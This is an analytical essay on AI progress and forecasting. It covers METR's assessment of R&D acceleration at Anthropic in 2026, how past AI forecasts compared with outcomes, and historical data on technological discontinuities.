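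The analysts also disagreed about which tests still had room for improvement. Point Estimate's strongest evidence against a big jump was CyberGym, where a model must write code that crashes a program through a known weakness. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI regards CyberGym as essentially saturated. Some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the weakness, and the instructions don't make clear that crashes from other weaknesses don't count. Anthropic reports that leading models cause some crash more than 95% of the time. If Epoch AI is right, a model that is much better at hacking might score hardly any higher.

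Tests near their ceilings can pull down a median lead. Suppose a model is 0, 0, 1, 9 and 10 months ahead on five tests, and the first three are close to their practical ceilings. The median lead is one month and the average is four. Epoch AI's index gives tests near their ceilings little weight when it rates the strongest models, and it included two new tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which scores were still far from the top. On this evidence, Epoch AI's larger figure is the better estimate for the April version, at least for turning a known weakness into a working attack.

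Serious software weaknesses reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This may not reflect a sudden new ability to find them, because Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. With that much searching, older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview on their code, which was already heavily checked and had been through several AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

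One milestone also made the jump look larger than it was. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the easier of the institute's two simulated attacks, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt. The milestone counted only complete runs, so a modest improvement was enough to reach it, as with GPT-3's sums.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of faster growth, because the models needed to answer the question were still internal. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

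METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to Zvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained its models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. The interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some data, but METR got most of what it asked for.

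The main result is a ratio of slopes, like the one Anthropic calculated in April. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In one year the company made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two. METR is a little more cautious overall. It estimates that the current pace on well-specified tasks is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Staff members disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

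METR had not expected a large acceleration. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a company normally needs a large increase in some input to go much faster. METR is confident that Anthropic's computing power for training did not start growing faster. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully independent AI contributions are still minor.

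METR saw no bottleneck likely to halt the acceleration within twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the cuts and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts, which they did. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to the German reprint *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds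 that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR doesn't take payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and it's hard to say whether a finding of very fast progress would help or hurt the sale. The removed evidence matters more than either organization's incentives. Outsiders can partly compare the benchmark scores behind the 1.9 figure with public results, but they have almost no way to check the 80% figure.

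### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

In an informal poll on the company's chat system in October, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers such self-reports very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

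Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. A spring poll similar to October's, with 130 responses, suggested that Mythos Preview made staff about four times as productive. Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times, since progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold gain. If Anthropic's conversion is right, even the 12-fold gain reported in October is far too small to double the pace, and METR's 80% must be too high. If Greenblatt's is right, the October poll would imply a larger speedup than METR found, so the staff must be exaggerating.

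Counts of code don't rely on self-reports but have a similar gap. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure in several economic models and estimated with each that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that AI-written code is as good and as concise as older code, which is doubtful. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

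METR also lists reasons why 1.9 might be wrong. It could be too high because the AECI consists mostly of tasks with easily checked results, or because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, which would make normal growth look like a speed-up. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI gains have sometimes understated the gains in practical use. METR does not quantify these effects, so the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the uncertainty.

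### Who was surprised

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, called the result very unexpected. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Eighty per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about that figure.) Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its model of AI progress. The most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. If METR is right, the surprise was more than 4.6 bits even under Kokotajlo's forecast.

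Nobody observes the speed-up directly, so how surprising it is depends on METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the pace is 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused a little over half of that increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.15. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so that outcome would have surprised him very little.

Anthropic's published estimates of its speed-up had been rising for weeks. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but did not find a sustained doubling of its pace. Its estimate in the document for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. The company's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as "dramatic acceleration", and after reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated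 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had criticized the company more strongly in May, when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's staff had better information than any of these forecasters because they had seen the scores of three unreleased models. The company finished training one in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. An outsider in August who gave a doubling a 4% chance and an employee who thought it likely could both have been reasoning well. OpenAI had the same advantage over outsiders before GPT-3.

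Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a great deal. They all now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that one would exist before 2029. The group used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

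These methods are less independent than they appear, because most of them draw on Anthropic's data for the same few months. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the group's old model and keeping only the simulated histories in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times by now. Fewer than one history in 25 did so even in Kokotajlo's version, so the date relies on the most extreme results of a model that had just failed. The faster pace might mean that progress is on one of those extreme paths, or that the model is wrong in some other way. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

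### One jump, a bend, or a different set of models?

A single jump would leave Anthropic's best models a constant distance above the old trend line, while faster growth would keep widening the gap. The table shows what each account predicts, using the old rate of 13.6 points a year and METR's speed-up of 1.9 times.

| Date | Single jump in April | Faster growth since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 0 points above the old trend | 4 points |
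| April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 5.8 points | 6 points |
| October 2026 | 5.8 points | 12 points |

The two accounts predicted almost the same score for April, so Mythos Preview's result alone could not show which was right. The evidence from February favours the single jump, because Opus 4.6 was almost exactly on the old line. However, Anthropic included Opus 4.6 when it fitted that line, which pulls the line towards the model's score. METR's time horizons also support the single jump, since Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate and about on it at 80%.

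The case for faster growth therefore depends mostly on the models that came after Mythos Preview, including the unreleased ones. Zvi acknowledges that with public models alone, one could still describe 2026 as a single step followed by the old rate, but argues that this description fails once the internal models are added. Adding them changes the estimate less than the shape of the trend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document, because METR included the newest unreleased models.

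The single jump is also harder to rule out than it may seem. A jump of 5.8 points on top of a year's ordinary growth would make the year's total about 1.4 times the usual amount, just below the bottom of METR's interval. If growth stayed normal until February and then sped up, the October scores imply about 2.3 times the old rate since then, instead of 1.9 times since October 2025. The choice of breakpoint still matters in November, but much less than it did in April, because eight months of results now follow Opus 4.6 instead of two.

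Counting unreleased models raises the same dating problem that Point Estimate noticed with Mythos Preview. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their public release and the newest ones by the end of training, two months before release. Fourteen months of progress then appear to fit into twelve, and a true speed-up of 1.6 looks like 1.9. A fair comparison requires dating every model the same way and including unreleased models from earlier years, such as one from 2022 that METR identified, as well as those from 2026.

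Progress at Anthropic most likely sped up between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, and Mythos Preview was the first clear sign. The industry as a whole may not have sped up, though. In the spring, the best models from all companies were at most a month or two ahead of their trend on Epoch AI's public index, and METR has studied only one company from the inside. Outsiders will be able to check part of the finding once Anthropic releases the three models and Epoch AI scores them. If the growth rate has doubled, those scores should keep pulling further above the old trend line, even when each model is plotted at its release date.

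## Forecasts that expected too much, and how the forecasts of 2025 scored

Most of the forecasts described so far were too low, partly because people remember the times AI reached a milestone early. Forecasters have also expected too much, sometimes even of game-playing programs. In 2016 a survey asked 352 experts when AI would manage various tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked the answers and found only one outcome outside the experts' 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

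### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford said it would put cars with no steering wheel or pedals into a ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

Tesla did not make the trip in time. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Argo AI, the company developing Ford's driving software, shut down in 2022. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the spring of 2025, more than eight years after Zimmer's forecast, it was selling about 250,000 rides a week in a handful of American cities. Nearly all ride-hailing passengers still had human drivers.

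Safety is a large part of the reason. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the road for every 100 million miles driven. Even if a company's cars never killed anyone, they would have to drive about 270 million miles before the company could show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far without a death.

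In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop, as better performance yields better data and better data improves performance. AlphaZero finished its training in a few hours, since losing a practice game does no harm. The process took more than two decades for cars, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

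### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. It gives each figure a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

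OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had AI valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. Measured by time taken, the pace was about a third of the prediction. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

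Other predictions were closer. OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly on schedule. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario expected to take nine months took about 14.

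The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Combining the individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse guide. The results differ because categories with more predictions count for more in the second method. If three predictions about computing power had a multiplier of 1 and one prediction in another category had 0.4, the average would be 0.85 over predictions and 0.7 over categories.

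The score also depends on what counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 seems the fairer score.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% to adjust the scenario's dates. Its final year, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

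By July 2026, preliminary analysis of newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would put the period between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace, but by a factor of less than two. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

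### The forecasters of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began a survey about the coming year, and 421 people answered it. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
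| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the tests, where their only large miss was underestimating the result on Cybench. They underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' usefulness for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, which amounts to a surprise of 1.7 bits.

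The FrontierMath result makes the respondents look better at forecasting than they were. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and while it was still open OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, which made the overall median accurate.

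Ajeya Cotra answered the same survey just before the o3 announcement and came third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that she predicted revenue of about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use.

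Part of Cotra's revenue error came from the survey, which gave revenue at the end of 2024 as about $4.5 billion. She had heard that the true figure was about $6.4 billion. She had expected revenue to grow nearly fourfold, which would give about $24 billion from the corrected figure. This removes about half of the error, but the companies' revenue still grew faster than she expected, almost fivefold.

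### Todd's scoring of experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Benjamin Todd makes the broadest claim that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that AI as capable as people might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the industry's hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the next 18 months and concluded that he had been too cautious. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

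Most of his comparisons use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute runs and that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
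| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours at the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was so low that the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cited the top quarter of superforecasters, who expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, as evidence of how much the panel disagreed. AI came within seven points of 60% in 2025.

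Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated low scores as if they rose in a straight line, although a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were much more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but mathematicians have not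 yet validated the solution. If it stands, Todd's surprise is at least 3.8 bits, because he had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### Do the comparisons hold up?

Todd is right about the direction, but his "almost everyone" leaves out the AI Digest survey. Months before Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, the survey's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025. They were right about FrontierMath, but their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which isn't among Todd's examples, was too high.

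Todd's claim that his FrontierMath forecast for 2030 (97%) had nearly come true by September 2026 also needs a qualification, because the 94% score comes from the benchmark after Epoch AI repaired it in June. He was forecasting scores on the earlier version, whose faulty problems probably made a score that high impossible. His 2026 forecast of 32% was still too low, because the score passed it before the repair.

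Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates a subtler bias. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low as soon as a model passes it, but can't be proved too high until December. A reviewer writing in October will therefore find the underestimates first, even if forecasters made both errors equally often. The only forecast that Todd thinks may have been too optimistic is still open. It put the leading companies' revenue at $225 billion at the end of 2026.

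He is more generous to company leaders than the evidence warrants. He writes that one would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. But taking 18 months instead of six is a multiplier of 0.33, a larger error than *AI 2027*'s. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* later put the share at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. Some of the leaders' boldest forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

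AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and the only correct one was that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Loud predictions are likely to be extreme, so one success in five is a poor guide to how accurate forecasters are in general.

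### Carlini's intervals

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, found a way to detect bad forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he asked readers to predict AI's progress up to 2027 and 2030. For each of 30 questions, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the human entrants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat.

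*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that on the contest question, no possible answer would fall inside more than half of the readers' ranges, though anyone could have answered 0% to 100%. If the readers were well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would contain the answer over many questions, so most of the ranges would overlap. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it was a fad.

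This helps explain how the same few years could produce confident errors in both directions, though it doesn't show which side is wrong, and Carlini's readers are not a random sample. Hypermind's forecasters also did badly in predicting 2022 results on MATH and MMLU because their ranges were too narrow.

### Test scores and practical use

The record only partly supports the common view that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical use. The 2022 tournament and Todd's panel support the first half, and forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists support the second. But the forecasters in the 2025 survey, who were unusually optimistic about AI, predicted test scores well and still greatly underestimated revenue. Even the share of work done with AI rose faster than most of Todd's panel expected.

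The overestimates, from Ford and Lyft to the ledger's failed predictions about radiologists, code and agents, were all forecasts that machines would take over most of some kind of work by a given date. Revenue can grow quickly without that, because a company can pay for AI and keep its staff. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. The pattern may partly reflect who was forecasting, since company leaders with products to sell made many of the claims about replacing workers, while panels of forecasters mostly answered questions about scores.

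The essayist Richard Hanania accepts that AI has improved as fast as its enthusiasts said and is puzzled by the lack of disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected it, because they distinguish AI methods, which can improve suddenly, from the products built with them and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast organisations change. Factories bought electric motors for decades but gained little from them until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. On this view, fast-growing AI revenue is compatible with slow economic effects.

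Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests overstate practical ability. Test makers prefer tasks with clear answers, which professional work often lacks. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of the cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before that happens. Forecasters have the same problem because they also need questions with clear answers, so they tend to choose exam-like milestones.

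Their argument explains driverless cars well, but it does less to explain why customers' spending grew almost fivefold in 2025, when the people most excited about AI had expected it to double or triple. It is also hard to test soon, because they expect large economic effects to take decades, and a few years without such effects would fit many other views. The share of work done with AI should provide evidence sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate of 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours for August 2024, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects 18% by 2030.

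## What the cases share, and how they compare with other technologies

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, for more than one reason. The table compares the cases. "Forecaster error" means that the measured quantity stayed on or near its trend, or at least showed no jump, but the forecasts were wrong. "Undecided" mostly means that nobody had measured the quantity long enough to establish a trend.

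| Case | Forecast | Result | Left its trend? | Input jump? | Did scoring exaggerate it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | A decade or more (Coulom); about 2015 (Yamashita) | Beat a professional in October 2015 | 1 to 2.5 years ahead on similar hardware, up to 12 otherwise | Yes | No | Forecaster error |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | About 85 on the hardest proteins by 2022, if the new trend lasted | 87 in 2020 | 1 to 5 years ahead, perhaps nearly 10 | Larger team; computing power unclear | No, the ceiling hid some of it | Discontinuity, but a small one |
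| GPT-3's loss, 2020 | Some researchers expected little from size | On its curve | 8 months to 2 years ahead by date | Yes | No | Forecaster error |
| GPT-3's new skills | None on record | 80% on three-digit addition | No trend to leave | Yes | Partly | Undecided |
| MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Only one earlier score | Unclear | No, but the deadline did | Undecided |
| MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | A year ahead at most | Unclear | No | Forecaster error |
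| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Chance of 2.3% (superforecasters) to 16% (Yudkowsky) | Gold | No trend when they forecast | Unclear | Partly | Undecided |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025–26 | 55% chance of passing 85% on the whole benchmark before 2028 | 6% to 97.6% in 14 months | 0 to 9 months ahead | Unclear | Yes | Near its trend, little surprise |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | No probabilities | 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | Sped up in early summer | Unclear | Partly | Undecided |
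| METR's time horizons | 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra's median) | About 40 hours by September | Yes, a bend around 2024 | Growing spending on reinforcement learning | Perhaps | Change of growth rate |
| Anthropic's pace, 2026 | Under 4% chance that AI would speed progress up this much | 1.9 times the old pace | Yes, since late 2025 | Not in computing power, according to METR | Perhaps | Change of growth rate, at one company |
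| Driverless cars | Most Lyft rides by 2021 | Nearly all riders still had human drivers in 2025 | No sign of it | No | No | Forecaster error, too fast |
| *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025 | The scenario's own pace | About 65% of that pace | No | No | Depends on the averaging | Forecaster error, too fast |

### Verdicts that could go the other way

Whether AlphaGo counts as a discontinuity depends on whether the effect of its hardware is subtracted. AI Impacts does not adjust for money or staff when it measures a jump, and it credits nuclear weapons with their full lead despite the Manhattan Project's cost. Under the same rules, AlphaGo's largest version was 12 years ahead at the long-run rate of progress. Subtracting a year or two for the recent slowdown leaves ten or eleven years, just enough to count as a discontinuity. At the faster rate of the early tree-search years, the lead would be four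 or five years, which would not count.

Whether to adjust for a jump in spending depends on the question. Someone forecasting what the best program will do next year should count the jump in full, because it changes the answer, while someone asking whether a new method has broken the pattern should take it out. In the discussion under *a prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on how often technologies jump, one participant defends taking it out because investment can be modelled separately, by looking at who has the money and how much more they could spend. That will be less reassuring to Kokotajlo, or anyone else who worries about a secret programme. Brundage concluded from AlphaGo that until people regularly forecast what different amounts of effort, data and hardware would achieve, breakthroughs may seem more surprising than they should.

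AlphaFold 2 is the only case in the table with the verdict "discontinuity", and a strict reader could reject that verdict because no estimate reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The argument for keeping it is that AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of the other teams, whereas the leading groups in most contests finish close together. The first AlphaFold gave the best model for about a third of the proteins. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97. Its lead was smaller on easier proteins. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* gives typical scores of about 87 for AlphaFold and 61 for the best of the other teams on the hardest proteins, and about 90 and 75 on moderately difficult ones. Anyone who dates the new trend from 2014 can still call the whole episode a change in growth rate with a good final year.

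MATH is classed as undecided because it had only one earlier data point. AI Impacts likewise doesn't measure the size of a jump when there are fewer than two. The Olympiad had no series of machine scores in early 2022, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 began at almost zero.

### Ten jumps worth a century

To find out how often technologies jump, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress from questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, acquaintances, and image searches for steep graphs. Its researchers looked for historical data on each one and ended up with 38 trends (Grace's summary gives 37 in one place and 38 in another), ranging from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented.

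Grace reports 63 events that each put a trend at least ten years ahead of its previous pace. Ten were jumps of more than a century and were robust, meaning they clearly broke an established trend. Another five were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 often appeared just as large but came from noisier or sparser data. Here are the ten robust jumps of more than a century, with sizes from AI Impacts.

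| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 | First of five record pyramids in about a century |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable in place of ships |
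| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A cable that lasted |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | A weapon meant to frighten a city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 | Fission, and enormous spending |
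| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials |

In several of the ten cases, one quantity had to reach a threshold before progress in another could count. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, planes were already about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gradual progress showed up in the record all at once. The missile jump had the same cause. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, because a chain reaction can't sustain itself without a critical mass of material. All-or-nothing marking had a similar effect on GPT-3's arithmetic, hiding its progress until whole answers came out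 right.

Two of the largest changes in science came from new physical effects. Fission releases far more energy from a given weight than any chemical reaction. Physicists thought the accepted theory of superconductivity ruled out the effect above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero), until a family of ceramics broke that limit in 1986 and passed 90 kelvin the next year. Several cases also involved unusual investment or determination. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The transatlantic telegraph might have come years later without Cyrus Field, who kept raising money after the early cables failed.

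The choice of measure matters as much for these events as it does for AI. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in power per weight, but it isn't clear that they were any cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. In the AI Impacts study, the 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and none of those had a jump equal to a century of earlier progress. A score on one benchmark is arguably more like a product feature than a measure of how well a product does its main job, which would help explain why scores on single benchmarks jump while success on office work rises gradually.

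Fifteen of the trends also had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap may come from the method. AI Impacts starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster run, so the first two points after growth speeds up sharply can register as jumps. Superconductors fit Grace's inference, since their record temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and 5.7 a year after it. The pyramids fit it only for a century, and after the fifth pyramid nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

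### Why the rate is a ceiling

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump worth a century of progress. That is a loose upper bound on the share for technologies in general, because people nominated the cases for looking abrupt. The researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, which would make the 32% too low, but the bias in the nominations probably has a much larger effect.

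In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid choosing technologies for their abruptness by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in it. He read up on each and judged that 19 had made a sudden jump in progress, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those, which would mean that four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, had a large and robust jump at some point.

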